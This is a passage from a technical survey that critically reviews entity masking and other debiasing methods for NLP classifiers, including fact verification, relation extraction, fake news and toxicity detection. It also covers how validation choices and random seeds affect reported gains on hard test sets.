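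The original text also shows which names match, but a classifier has to recognise matches among thousands of different names, many of them rare. With numbered tags, a match looks the same whichever company it involves, so what the classifier learns from one pair applies to other pairs.

The "e" tags explicitly mark names that are missing from the claim, which the original text leaves implicit. Some of the five-point gain over unmasked text may come from this hint rather than from hiding the names. Suntwal and colleagues did not test a version that kept the names and added the same marks, which would have separated the two effects.

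Their evidence that names caused the transfer errors is indirect. They looked at FEVER pairs that the classifier trained on FNC got wrong and the one trained on FEVER got right. The words that only the first classifier weighted heavily were mostly nouns, and 43% of those noun phrases were names. This shows which words the classifier focused on, but not that a different name would have changed its answer. Masking also only partly addresses the cue that prompted their work, the phrase "American author", which had the same label in 31 of 34 statements. Phrase-based weights are better suited to a phrase like this because "author" is not a name.

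### Consistent and inconsistent recogniser errors

If matching is what counts, a wrong type should do less harm than a missed mention. Two follow-up papers from the same group contain examples of both. In *Data and Model Distillation as a Solution for Domain-transferable Fact Verification* (Mithun, Suntwal and Surdeanu, 2021), one claim is that Mark Zuckerberg made the Forbes list of "The World's Most Powerful People". The recogniser labelled "The World" as the title of a written work in both the claim and the evidence, so the tags still match. The system also gave "Mark Zuckerberg" and "Zuckerberg" the same tag, which avoided the kind of mismatch seen with the A380.

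The other example, from *Students Who Study Together Learn Better* (Mithun, Suntwal and Surdeanu, 2021), is about J. R. R. Tolkien and his character Gimli. One recogniser labelled Gimli a location, again in both texts. With its most specific types, however, Tolkien became "authorC1" in the claim but "authorE1" at one point in the evidence. The first error produces a strange sentence about an author creating a location, while the second makes Tolkien look like two different authors to the classifier.

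Better recognisers reduce the problem but do not remove it. Cohen and colleagues estimate that their recogniser missed 10–13% of the mentions in their training text. They also did not link different forms of a name, so "Barack Obama" and "President Obama" generally got different tags. It is therefore worth checking by hand, before training, how often an entity that occurs in both the claim and the evidence gets the same tag in each, because a recogniser's overall accuracy does not measure this.

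### The extension to natural language inference

Panenghat, Suntwal and colleagues (2020), in *Towards the Necessity for Debiasing Natural Language Inference Datasets*, applied numbered tags to MNLI and trained two classifiers without tuning them:

| Classifier | Matched genres, original | Matched genres, masked | Mismatched genres, original | Mismatched genres, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 61.0% | 64.5% | 61.4% | 64.9% |
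| ESIM | 68.8% | 68.1% | 69.4% | 69.1% |

The weaker classifier gained more than three points, and the stronger one lost slightly. Neither test set is hard, so these results provide little evidence about dataset bias. They are consistent with numbered tags mainly helping a classifier that matches names poorly on its own.

Masking names barely changed accuracy when Panenghat and colleagues trained Decomposable Attention on MNLI and tested it on MedNLI, a medical inference dataset. Accuracy was 51.5% with the original text and 51.6% with masked text. Their recogniser was designed to detect people and organisations, but the medical texts mention diseases and symptoms, so it probably replaced very little.

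They also examined individual FNC predictions. In one example, the headline claimed that Trump fired Comey over the mishandling of Clinton's emails, and the correct label for the article was "disagree". The classifier trained on the original text predicted "agree", the label that accompanied "Clinton" 63% of the time in their count, while the one trained on masked text predicted the correct label. Hand-picked examples don't show how often masking corrects such errors.

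The masked classifier's mistakes suggest a drawback of marking overlap. Nearly half were incorrect predictions of "agree", and in 84% of those the correct label was "discuss". In one case, the headline announced that HP would split in two, but the article reported the plan as a rumour. The names match, and the difference lies in phrases such as "if the report is accurate". Hanselowski and colleagues had already found that shared vocabulary misled FNC classifiers, and numbered tags make shared names even easier to spot.

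The tags can also become cues for the label. In the training data, 62% of occurrences of "person-c1" came with the label "agree", compared with 55% of all examples. Panenghat and colleagues acknowledge that they removed some biases and created new ones. This cue is much weaker than "did not" is in FEVER.

### A teacher that sees the names

Masking can also hide facts that the classifier needs. Mithun and colleagues point out that if a tag replaces "China", the classifier can no longer tell that the text concerns an Asian country. Suppose the claim is that a firm opened a factory in Asia, and the evidence is that it opened one in China. The evidence supports the claim, but after masking, the two places have different tags, so the claim and evidence appear to contradict each other.

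Mithun and colleagues responded in two ways. They used a recogniser with finer types, such as "author" instead of "person", and they trained two BERT models together. The teacher reads the original text and the student reads the masked version. Each has its own cross-entropy loss, and a third term, the consistency loss, penalises the squared difference between their scores for each label. After training, only the student classifies new texts, so the method costs no more to run than an ordinary classifier. The results, averaged over three runs, were:

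| BERT trained on | FEVER → FEVER | FEVER → FNC | FNC → FNC | FNC → FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 94.2% | 68.9% | 96.4% | 73.2% |
| Masked text | 92.0% | 54.3% | 96.2% | 63.0% |
| Masked text, with teacher | 89.4% | 73.1% | 98.9% | 74.6% |

Masking alone, which had helped Decomposable Attention, lowered BERT's transfer accuracy by 15 and 10 points. BERT's pretraining data contains many names, so the model probably matches them well already. Tags like "personC1" do not appear in that data, so BERT has to learn what they mean during fine-tuning. The paper's table also lists results for BERT with the coarser tags from 2019, but those numbers are identical to the earlier ones for Decomposable Attention, so they are not evidence about BERT.

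With the teacher, the student beat BERT trained on the original text by 4.2 points on FNC and 1.4 on FEVER. Both differences were statistically significant in a test that resampled the test examples, but that test does not account for differences between training runs, which seem considerable. In the group's second paper, the same type of BERT model, trained on the original FEVER text, scored 66.7% on FNC instead of 68.9%. If the FNC figures are plain accuracies, as the paper labels them, the student's 73.1% is about what it would get by always answering "unrelated".

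The method also only partly resolves the objection about China. The student can learn from the teacher's confidence about a training pair, but at test time its input still contains two different tags for Asia and China, which don't show whether the second place is inside the first. Mithun and colleagues suggest that the consistency loss may simply act as regularisation by averaging the behaviour of the two models.

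Their second paper supports that explanation. Mithun and colleagues trained four students together, one on the original text and three on differently masked versions, with a consistency loss between every pair, and kept the best. With the standard BERT model, transfer accuracy rose from 66.7% to 75.4% when training on FEVER and testing on FNC, and from 73.8% to 75.5% in the other direction. Accuracy fell by six points when FEVER was used for both training and testing. The best student trained on FEVER was the one given the original text, which they took as a sign that the right amount of masking depends on the dataset. The larger transfer gain therefore came from a classifier whose input included every name, so hiding names at test time cannot explain it.

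### Masking for larger language models

If BERT struggles because the tags are unfamiliar, one solution is to use them from the start of pretraining. Cohen and colleagues trained models on up to 20 billion tokens of text, replacing names with numbered tags such as "PERSON467" but keeping dates and quantities. They then fine-tuned the models on masked versions of each task. On FEVER, a model with 1.7 billion parameters reached an F1 score of 95.1, compared with 86.0 for the same model trained on the original text. But this is an ordinary test, and masking leaves phrases such as "did not" in place, so the gain does not show that the model relies less on such phrases.

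In one of their comparisons relevant to overlap, replacing names with random names of the same type raised the FEVER score from 77.1 to 79.2, and replacing them with numbered tags raised it to 81.4. The random replacements apparently did not stay the same across repeated mentions of a name. The table seems to combine results from different training sizes, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

The replacements also ranked in the same order for a model not trained on masked text. Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o mini on reasoning problems with long texts and many names. It scored 0.70 with numbered tags, 0.58 with plain type labels and 0.52 when one marker replaced every name. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, which converts tags in the answer back into names, because this is impossible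 when several people share a tag.

Numbered tags did not always preserve enough information, though. When the same model had to answer questions from retrieved documents, the tags lowered its score from 0.80 to 0.32. But on a similar task, Cohen and colleagues' models answered more questions correctly from retrieved Wikipedia passages with numbered tags. Training on the tags is a likely reason for the difference, although the tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison.

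Large language models can also misuse names because they have memorised facts associated with them. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) gave models pairs such as "George Bush resided in Texas" and "George Bush is a politician from Texas". The first sentence does not entail the second, but GPT-3.5 was 2.2 times as likely to predict entailment from such an unrelated premise if it classed the hypothesis as true.

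McKenna and colleagues then replaced the names with placeholders such as "location X", using the same one in both sentences. They scored the models on a scale from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect. Where relying on memory favoured the wrong answer, GPT-3.5's score rose from 10.8 to 18.8. Where it favoured the right one, the score fell from 85.0 to 67.1. The share of real entailments that GPT-3.5 recognised also fell, from 92% to 76%.

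With the names masked, the three models tested relied more on word frequency. They tended to answer "entailment" when the premise used rarer words than the hypothesis, as with "sprint" and "run". This often gives the right answer because specific words are usually rarer than general ones. Masking widened the average gap between pairs that follow this pattern and pairs that contradict it from 10 to 16 points.

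## Masking names where the name carries information

In fact verification, names matter mostly for whether they match across two texts, and numbered tags preserve those matches. In other tasks, the name itself is both a source of bias and evidence for the correct label. A relation classifier can use "JFK International Airport" to identify a place, and a toxicity filter can use the word "women" to identify whom a comment attacks. Masking such words removes the evidence along with the source of bias.

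### Names in relation extraction

Each example in the relation extraction dataset TACRED marks one entity as the subject and another as the object. The test set has 15,509 examples but only 420 different subjects, and the company ShopperTrak is the subject of 270 of them. In *How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?*, Wang, Hooi and colleagues (2023) found that the names alone pointed to the correct relation in more than 70% of examples. *Learning from Context or Names?* (2020) reports that "Washington" occurs in the training set only as a person's state of residence, and "Bank of America Corp." only with the label "no relation".

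A relation classifier does better with both the names and the rest of the sentence than with either alone. *More Data, More Relations, More Context and More Openness* (2020) reports an F1 score of 66.6 on TACRED with both, 55.4 with the names masked and 41.2 with only the names.

Much of the information in a name is the entity's type. In *Improving Relation Extraction by Pre-trained Language Representations* (2019), markers that gave each entity's type and its role as subject or object scored 67.4, compared with 62.8 for the original names. But in one example from *Learning from Context or Names?*, a classifier that saw only types missed the relation between "Ruben" and "Ruben van Assouw", which the shared first name makes obvious.

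Masking also seems to make a model use more of the sentence. *TACRED Revisited* (Alt, Gabryszak and Hennig, 2020) compared SpanBERT, which masks the two entity names, with KnowBERT, which does not. Both scored about 89 on examples that state a relation between two entities of the same type. With only the two entities and the words between them left in the text, SpanBERT fell to 58 and KnowBERT to 84. KnowBERT scored slightly higher on the whole test set, but SpanBERT led by 61.9 to 58.7 when harder examples counted for more. The two models also differ in their pretraining, so masking may not be the only reason for these results.

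Small differences in TACRED scores mean little. Alt and colleagues rechecked the test examples that 49 models most often misclassified and relabelled half of them. With the corrected labels, the models' average score rose from 62.1 to 70.1.

### What happens when the names change

Wang and colleagues built a hard test by replacing people and organisations in TACRED with random names of the same type from Wikipedia. They tested LUKE, a language model with special representations for entities, and IRE, a system that already marks each name with its type. These are the F1 scores:

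| Input or training method | LUKE, original test | LUKE, replaced names | IRE, original test | IRE, replaced names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.7 | 45.0 | 74.6 | 49.3 |
| Name and type hidden | 21.3 | 21.0 | 22.0 | 21.8 |
| Type marker only | 44.9 | 45.9 | 60.9 | 61.3 |
| Name with type marker | 72.3 | 61.2 | 74.6 | 49.3 |
| Resampling | 73.1 | 45.8 | 73.9 | 49.6 |
| Focal loss | 72.9 | 47.1 | 74.1 | 49.5 |
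| CoRE | 74.6 | 61.7 | 74.7 | 64.2 |

Resampling and focal loss barely helped, probably because a name that occurs with only one relation has no counterexamples to emphasise. CoRE did best with both models. It keeps the names, but also runs the model on the names alone and uses the result to correct the prediction from the full input.

With type markers only, replacing the names in the test hardly changes the scores because the classifier never receives the names. Using only type markers raised IRE's score by 12 points on the test with replaced names but lowered it by almost 14 on the original test. LUKE's score rose by less than one point with replaced names and fell by 28 on the original test.

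The test exaggerates how much ordinary name changes matter. Whenever a model still gave the right answer, the procedure tried another name, up to 200 times. If a model fails on 1% of possible names for a sentence, it has an 87% chance of failing at least once in 200 attempts. The scores are therefore closer to a model's performance on the worst names than on typical ones.

### The challenge set of Rosenman and colleagues

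Type markers also let a classifier use the entity types as a cue. Only one of TACRED's 41 relations connects a person with a religion, so a classifier can guess that relation from the types alone. Rosenman, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Exposing Shallow Heuristics of Relation Extraction Models with Challenge Data*, ran a classifier on 21,284 Wikipedia sentences that mention both a person and a religion. The classifier predicted the relation in 38% of them. The team checked 100 of these predictions and found that 42 were wrong.

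A second shortcut combines the entity types with an event mentioned somewhere in the sentence. From "Ed was born in 1561, the son of John", a classifier may conclude that John was born in 1561. TACRED's annotators labelled only 17.2% of the entity pairs that could have had one of its relations, and they favoured pairs that did have one. The training set therefore contains few examples that would teach a model to check whose birth the sentence describes.

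Rosenman and colleagues built the challenge set from Wikipedia sentences in which SpanBERT assigned the same relation to two or more entity pairs, then checked the pairs by hand. The set has 10,844 pairs from 3,000 sentences. SpanBERT was right about 89.7% of the pairs that had the relation but only 42.5% of those that did not. KnowBERT, which receives the names as input, scored 84.2% and 62.9%. The comparison is unfair to SpanBERT because the team selected the sentences using SpanBERT's suspected errors. They did not test the same model with and without masking, but masking could hardly solve the problem, because "Ed" and "John" would both be replaced by "person".

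Adding counterexamples worked much better. When the team added half of the challenge set to the training data, SpanBERT's accuracy on pairs without the relation rose from 41.6% to 83.4% on the other half. Its accuracy on pairs with the relation fell from 89.5% to 85.7%, and its TACRED score stayed at about 71. The added and tested pairs were selected the same way, so the gain may be smaller on other sentences.

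### Limiting the name's influence

Mensah, Kochkina and colleagues (2025), in *A Variational Approach for Mitigating Entity Bias in Relation Extraction*, reduce the information from a name without removing all of it. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, x. For the words in the two names, a small extra network turns x into a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and then draws a random value z = μ + σε for each number, where ε is standard normal noise. The classifier receives a mixture of the two:

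x′ = (1 − β)x + βz

Mensah and colleagues set β to 0.5. All other words keep their original x. The training loss adds a penalty to cross-entropy, which for each number in the list is

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The penalty is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, which makes z random noise with the same distribution for every name. A more informative z, with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, has a penalty of 3.8. Training therefore favours keeping information about a name in z only if it improves classification enough to outweigh the penalty. But the penalty doesn't apply to x, half of which always reaches the classifier, so the classifier still receives the name in a weaker form.

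The team tested the method on TACRED, on financial texts (REFinD) and on biomedical texts (BioRED). They replaced names using the procedure of Wang and colleagues. These are the F1 scores for LUKE, averaged over three runs:

| Method | TACRED, original | TACRED, replaced | REFinD, original | REFinD, replaced | BioRED, original | BioRED, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.1 | 63.8 | 75.0 | 73.4 | 56.9 | 51.8 |
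| Masking | 63.6 | 61.7 | 71.4 | 71.4 | 53.2 | 40.2 |
| Swapping names | 66.6 | 60.3 | 74.3 | 72.9 | 56.2 | 46.7 |
| Averaging similar names | 68.6 | 64.8 | 74.5 | 73.8 | 58.3 | 53.4 |
| Variational method | 70.4 | 66.5 | 75.4 | 74.8 | 61.2 | 58.7 |

Masking and swapping names did worse than standard training on every test. The variational method gained 2.7 points on TACRED with replaced names and lost 0.7 on the original test. With RoBERTa, it gained 5.7 points and lost 0.1, but an older method did about as well on the replaced names, scoring 67.5 compared with 67.2. The older method replaces a name's representation with the centre of a region around similar names.

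The BioRED results are harder to interpret. Masking hides the names from the model, so replacing them should not affect its score, yet the score fell by 13 points. Either masking missed some names or the two test sets differ in other ways, so the 6.9-point gain from the variational method may not come entirely from how it treats names.

The results also depend heavily on how researchers implement masking and replacement. On TACRED, LUKE with masking scored 63.6 in Mensah and colleagues' experiments but 44.9 with type markers in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Replacing names lowered the standard model's score by seven points in the first set of experiments and 28 in the second, perhaps because Mensah and colleagues tried fewer names for each sentence.

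The size of σ² indicates how much the model relies on context instead of the name. On REFinD with replaced names, the F1 score was 74.0 for all examples but 54.6 for the tenth of examples with the highest σ². Some sentences apparently don't contain enough information without the name.

### Fake news and names that go out of date

A fake news detector has a different problem, because public figures change jobs and the news about them changes too. Murayama, Wakamiya and Aramaki (2021), in *Mitigation of Diachronic Bias in Fake News Detection Dataset*, compared datasets from different years. In MultiFC, a collection of fact-checked claims, 69% of the occurrences of "Barack Obama" from 2007 to 2015 are in fake items. In Constraint, a set of 2020 posts about COVID-19, the figure for "Donald Trump" is 98%.

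They tried deleting all names, replacing them with types, and replacing people's names with their roles. They took the roles from a version of Wikidata, a public database, from about the time of each dataset. For example, "Barack Obama" in 2015 and "Donald Trump" in 2020 would both become "President of the United States". Role masking leaves the names of places and organisations unchanged unless it is combined with one of the other methods.

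The table shows BERT's accuracy. In the last two columns, each figure is an average over three models, each trained on a different one of the other datasets:

| Replacement | MultiFC, same period | MultiFC, trained on 2012–2015 and tested on 2016–2018 | Other datasets → MultiFC | Other datasets → Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1% | 63.9% | 52.6% | 53.1% |
| Deletion | 65.6% | 65.9% | 54.2% | 66.0% |
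| Types | 65.9% | 63.9% | 52.9% | 60.4% |
| Roles | 67.5% | 66.4% | 54.5% | 63.3% |
| Roles, other names deleted | 66.0% | 67.1% | 53.4% | 61.6% |
| Roles, types for other names | 66.0% | 64.4% | 52.5% | 59.9% |

Always choosing the more common label would score about 52% on both datasets, so the unmasked models learned almost nothing that transferred. Transfer to MultiFC stayed poor with every method. On Constraint, deletion gained 13 points and roles 10, but the gains varied greatly with the training data. Deletion raised the accuracy of the model trained on celebrity news from 58.3% to 76.3%, while types lowered it to 56.8%. The other two datasets have about 50 and 100 test articles, which is too few for useful tests.

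The comparison over time is the most informative because the source stays the same. Replacing names with roles gained 2.5 points, and doing so while deleting the other names gained 3.2. Both gains were statistically significant. Replacing names with entity types gained nothing. Murayama and colleagues favour roles, but deleting names did nearly as well over time and better on the Constraint dataset, and it needs no database.

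Their role labels were also unreliable. In a 2020 post, they replaced the name of Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, with "Chief Minister of Gujarat", an office he had left in 2014. The second most common role in their 2016 election data was "Attorney General of Arkansas", presumably from Bill Clinton, who held that office in the 1970s. Role masking should use the position a person held when the text appeared. Even a correct role can be a cue, since a detector trained mainly on fake stories about one president may be more likely to label stories about the next one as fake.

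Zhu and colleagues keep the names and try to subtract their contribution. They train a detector on the full text together with a second model that sees only the names. Each produces a score, the logarithm of the odds that an item is fake, and training combines them:

combined score = 0.8 × detector's score + 0.2 × name model's score

The name model also has its own loss, so it learns what the names predict. After training, the detector runs without the name model. The method resembles a product of experts, with the important difference that it weights the two scores before adding them.

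Suppose 97% of the items about one politician are real and nothing else in their text helps to classify them. The name model learns a score of −3.5, which corresponds to 97% real. Because the weights add up to one, the combined score reaches −3.5 only if the detector's score is also −3.5. If training runs to completion, the detector therefore learns the full association with the name. In a product of experts, its score could stay at zero, which corresponds to 50% real. Any benefit from the weighted version must come from how training proceeds before completion.

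The gains were small but fairly consistent. Zhu and colleagues trained five detectors on items up to 2017 and tested them on items from 2018. Macro-F1 rose by 1.1 to 2.6 points on Weibo and by 0.1 to 1.1 on GossipCop. BERT's score rose from 76.0 to 77.1 on Weibo and from 78.7 to 79.7 on GossipCop. They also tested the detectors on ten months of data from their own detection system in 2021, with 30,977 real and 774 fake items. There, macro-F1 rose by 0.6% to 2.6% relative to the original detectors, although one detector's accuracy fell by 0.8%. They do not give absolute scores for this test. Their method also randomly deleted or masked words and names during training, which may explain some of the improvement.

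### Identity words in toxicity detection

Deleting "Muslim" from "I am a Muslim" removes a possible cause of a false positive, but deleting "Muslims" from "Muslims should be deported" hides the target of the attack. Replacing the word with a marker such as "religious group" would at least show that the comment is about a group of people.

*On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021) measured how often a hate speech classifier flagged harmless texts that contain words such as "woman", "gay" or "black". Hiding these words reduced the false positive rate from 32.5% to 21.7%, while overall performance fell by about two points. The classifier still flagged some harmless texts when these words were hidden, so it must also have relied on other words.

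An alternative is to leave the words in the text but penalise the model for relying on them. *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020) adds this term to the loss:

α × Σ φ(w)²

Here φ(w) measures how much an identity word w contributes to the prediction, and α sets the strength of the penalty. In the simplest version, φ(w) is the change in the prediction when the word is masked. The model can still read the word, but the penalty pushes the word's contribution towards zero. The paper's baseline deletes identity words from both training and test texts. A later *Reproducibility Report* (2021) describes a trade-off similar to the one with masking, in which lower false positive rates on New York Times text came with poor detection of hate speech.

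Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025), in *Debiasing by obfuscating with 007-classifiers promotes fairness in multi-community settings*, change words only in the training data. They collect harmless tweets that a toxicity classifier wrongly flagged. In each one, they replace the word that contributes most to a classifier's decision with a random word, and repeat this until the decision changes. They then add the altered tweet to the training set as a harmless example.

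The study measured bias as the difference in false positive rates between communities inferred from dialect. On three datasets, a simple neural network's bias fell by 6.3% to 13.7%, with little or no loss in F1 score for any community. Resampling and other standard methods often reduced bias by more than 10%, but usually with more errors for some communities. This supports adding counterexamples instead of hiding words at test time, although the study did not test identity masking for comparison.

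### A direct comparison for sentiment

Mowery (2022), in *Neural Contrastive Clustering*, compared masking with another correction for a classifier that detects anger in Reddit posts about COVID-19. Because people often write angrily about "hydroxychloroquine" or "mandates", the classifier could treat these words as signs of anger even in calm sentences. An annotator marked 1,029 such words among the 10,000 most frequent, and Mowery replaced them with "it" in the test sentences.

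The other correction was adversarial training. A second part of the network tried to predict whether a sentence had a recognisable topic, while the shared part learned to make that prediction fail. Nobody had to list any words. These are the results for the simpler of two networks:

| Method | F1 for all sentences | Accuracy on calm sentences that could be mistaken for angry ones |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.61 | 33% |
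| Masking | 0.59 | 42% |
| Adversarial training | 0.59 | 67% |
| Both | 0.58 | 57% |

Masking achieved about a quarter of the gain from adversarial training and lowered F1 by the same amount. But the comparison puts masking at a disadvantage, because Mowery masked only the test sentences and the classifier had learned from text in which the words were visible. Training on masked text might have worked better. The number of calm but easily misread sentences is also unclear, because the paper gives 263 for both the whole collection and the test set, which contains only a fifth of the data.

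### Anonymising text for a large language model

Names also affect the labels that large language models assign without task-specific training. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models on similar texts that varied in a first name or the dialect. These changes shifted judgements of character, competence and employability in line with stereotypes. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024), models rated political statements more positively with the name of the Austrian Greens or Social Democrats than with no party name, and more negatively with the name of the People's Party or the Freedom Party. Human coders in an earlier study had reacted only to the Greens and the Freedom Party.

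Removing names prevents the model from reacting to them directly. *What is in a name?* (2025) proposes this for text embeddings, the lists of numbers that computers use to compare texts. Replacing names with invented ones is less safe. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) replaced politicians' names with fictional ones and found that these also introduced bias, with non-Western names more common among the negative results.

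Anonymising can also remove useful information. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, had GPT-4o mini read about 2,500 transcripts of companies' conference calls and estimate the risk of a credit downgrade within a year. All the calls took place after the model's training data ended, so it could not have memorised the outcomes. They compared the original transcripts with two anonymised versions:

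| Transcript | Increase in downgrade probability for a score one standard deviation higher | Company guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.1 points | |
| Numbered placeholders | 4.7 points | 67% |
| Masked by a language model, then paraphrased if still recognisable | 4.9 points | 9% |

Both versions weakened the prediction by a similar amount, but the placeholders gave little anonymity because GPT-4o mini could still recognise most of the companies behind them. Wu and colleagues explain the loss with the example of an announcement of 10,000 layoffs, which may signal distress at a struggling retailer but good cost control at a profitable technology company. They also masked numbers and dates, so masking names caused only part of the loss. Keeping either the numbers or the names of people and organisations preserved more of the predictive value than keeping the names of places.

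Deußer and colleagues tested five models from 2024 on eleven benchmarks, with names replaced by numbered tags. The average score fell by 6.9 points for Qwen2.5-72B, one of the two strongest models, and by 2.3 for the weakest. Telling GPT-4o mini that the text was anonymised made no consistent difference. Four of the five models improved on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, with Llama 3.1 rising from 0.70 to 0.78. The researchers suggest that names can trigger false associations. But their recogniser also hid "Earth" and "Sun" in a question about what causes a solar eclipse, which made it impossible to answer. The benchmarks mostly measure knowledge and reasoning, so the results show how anonymising affects those abilities but give little evidence of whether it makes classification fairer.

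### Choosing what to hide

A practical way to choose is to cover the names in a sample of training texts and ask people to label them. What they need to know about a name determines what the classifier should see:

| What people need to know to choose the right label | What to do |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the name | Delete it |
| What kind of thing it refers to | Replace it with its type |
| A person's office or occupation | Replace it with the role held at the time of the text |
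| Which person, group or organisation it is | Keep it and correct the training instead |

Fake news detection often belongs in the first row, particularly when the detector will judge later news. Roles are worth the extra work only if the database has reliable dates. Toxicity detection usually belongs in the last row because the target matters, and adding counterexamples is a better first choice there than deletion.

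Relation extraction seems to belong in the second row, but Mensah and colleagues' results support keeping the name in a weakened form when the classifier is a strong pretrained model. Type markers are still reasonable if misleading names are a serious concern and a large drop in performance on familiar names is acceptable. In every case, the comparison should include the unmasked classifier and use later texts or texts with replaced names, because masking can do worse than no defence even on those texts.

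## Setting the strength of a defence without looking at the hard test

Each defence has a setting that controls how strongly it acts: the amount of text masked in entity masking, the size of the weights in reweighting, the ratio between groups in resampling, and γ in focal loss. Developers also have to choose when to stop training. They usually train several versions of a model and keep the one that does best on validation data, which are labelled examples held back from training. If these examples come from the same source as the training data, developers tend to end up with a version in which the defence has little or no effect.

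### Why ordinary validation data favour no defence

In the toy set of 100 claims, a classifier that uses only the phrase "did not" gets 82 right. Suppose a defended classifier ignores the phrase, compares each claim with its evidence and gets 80% right in every group. On validation data with the same mix of groups, the first classifier scores higher, 82% to 80%, although its worst-group accuracy is 0%.

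The same thing happens with γ. Rajič and colleagues trained two models on each of two datasets, and γ = 5 gave the best score on HANS in all four cases. Accuracy on the ordinary test set was highest with γ = 0 in three cases and with γ = 0.5 in the fourth, where it beat γ = 0 by 0.06 points. Choosing γ on the hard subsets of SNLI and MNLI would have given the same four values as choosing it on the ordinary test sets. Hard validation data therefore help only if they test the cue that the defence is supposed to correct.

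### Choosing the strength on the test itself

HANS has no official validation set, so some researchers have tuned their methods on the test examples. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues report results for debiased focal loss with and without this tuning. With the default γ = 2, BERT scored 69.3% on HANS. They then tried five values from 0.5 to 4 on HANS and picked γ = 3, which scored 72.0%. The gain over cross-entropy rose from 7.4 to 10.1 points, while accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.0% to 82.8%.

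Some of the extra 2.7 points could be luck. The runs with γ = 3 had a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so an average over four runs has a standard error of 0.7. If all five settings were equally good and varied this much, the best would score about 0.8 points too high on average. The rest is probably a real improvement on HANS, but it may not carry over to other texts.

The choice of stopping point alone can have an equally large effect. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, saved BERT at regular intervals during ordinary training, with no defence. On a fifth of HANS, the version that did best on MNLI scored 61.6%, while the version that did best on the other four fifths of HANS scored 64.3%. A study that chose its defended model on HANS and its baseline on MNLI could report a gain of almost three points from a defence that does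 nothing.

*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) reports that almost all methods evaluated on VQA-CP used its test set to choose their models. VQA-CP is a dataset of questions about images in which the usual answers to each type of question differ between training and test data, and it has no official validation set. Researchers also usually measured ordinary accuracy after retraining on a different split of the data. The two accuracies they reported therefore belonged to different models, so nobody could tell how much ordinary accuracy a model had lost in exchange for its gain on the hard test.

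### Early stopping can create a gain

In their main experiments, Rajič and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI for up to ten passes and kept the version with the lowest loss on the mismatched validation set. They also report results without early stopping, for which they chose γ on HANS:

| Training | HANS, cross-entropy | HANS, focal loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With early stopping | 52.2% | 59.5% (γ = 5) | 7.3 points |
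| Without early stopping | 64.8% | 65.2% (γ = 0.5) | 0.5 points |

Dropping early stopping raised the cross-entropy score by 12.6 points, far more than focal loss had gained. The remaining difference between the two losses is smaller than the standard deviation of either. The best setting on HANS was γ = 0.5, so the larger values tested cannot have scored above 65.2%. Most of focal loss's original gain therefore seems to depend on a baseline that had stopped training too soon. Accuracy on MNLI was also slightly higher without early stopping, at 84.1% for both losses.

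*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) helps explain why. It tracked BERT's accuracy on all MNLI validation examples and on the few that resemble HANS. Average accuracy levelled off after about five passes, but accuracy on the HANS-like examples kept rising until about the tenth. The validation loss increased while average accuracy hardly changed. A rule that stops at the lowest validation loss can therefore end training before the model has learned much from the counterexamples.

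Focal loss may delay early stopping because it keeps models less confident, and validation loss tends to rise when a model becomes very confident about its mistakes. The runs with γ = 5 may simply have trained for longer than those with cross-entropy, but Rajič and colleagues do not report when each run stopped.

Zhou and colleagues found little support for the hope that the mismatched set, with its different genres, would be a better guide to performance on new kinds of text. During training, accuracy on the matched and mismatched sets rose and fell almost in step, with a rank correlation above 0.95. Both were much less closely related to accuracy on HANS.

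Longer training does not suit every defence, because the effect of weights can fade as training continues. In Idrissi and colleagues' experiments on MNLI, the best model trained for 2.0 passes with group-balanced sampling, 4.6 with standard training and 5.6 with group subsampling. Comparing methods at only one training length can therefore favour one of them by accident.

### What group labels are worth in the validation set

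Idrissi and colleagues measured the cost of choosing models without group labels. They selected the settings and stopping point once by worst-group accuracy on the validation set and once by average accuracy. The table shows the resulting worst-group accuracy on the test sets, averaged over two text and two image datasets:

| Method | Chosen with group labels | Chosen by average accuracy | Loss |
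|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 73.5% | 57.9% | 15.6 points |
| Just Train Twice | 74.1% | 54.4% | 19.7 points |
| Class-balanced sampling | 76.2% | 63.1% | 13.1 points |
| Class subsampling | 69.6% | 45.2% | 24.4 points |
| Group-balanced sampling | 78.4% | 61.2% | 17.2 points |
| Group subsampling | 78.8% | 68.4% | 10.4 points |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 65.6% | 14.9 points |

Standard training with group labels only in the validation set did better than every defence whose settings were chosen without group labels. If only a small part of the data can be labelled by group, it therefore makes sense to start with the validation set. Without those labels, Just Train Twice did worse than even standard training.

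Group subsampling probably lost the least because it depends less on early stopping and regularisation, so poorly chosen settings hurt it less. It also has no strength setting.

### Variation between random seeds

Two training runs with identical settings can produce very different models. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the final classification layer. Accuracy on MNLI was always between 83.6% and 84.8%. But on HANS pairs in which the hypothesis rearranges words from the premise and does not follow from it, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, with a standard deviation of 12 points. On the subset of these pairs that swap subject and object, it ranged from 0% to 66%.

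With a standard deviation of 12 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 17. If the scores are normally distributed, two runs of the same method will differ by more than 17 points about a third of the time. A researcher who ran cross-entropy once and a useless defence once could easily mistake such a difference for a large effect.

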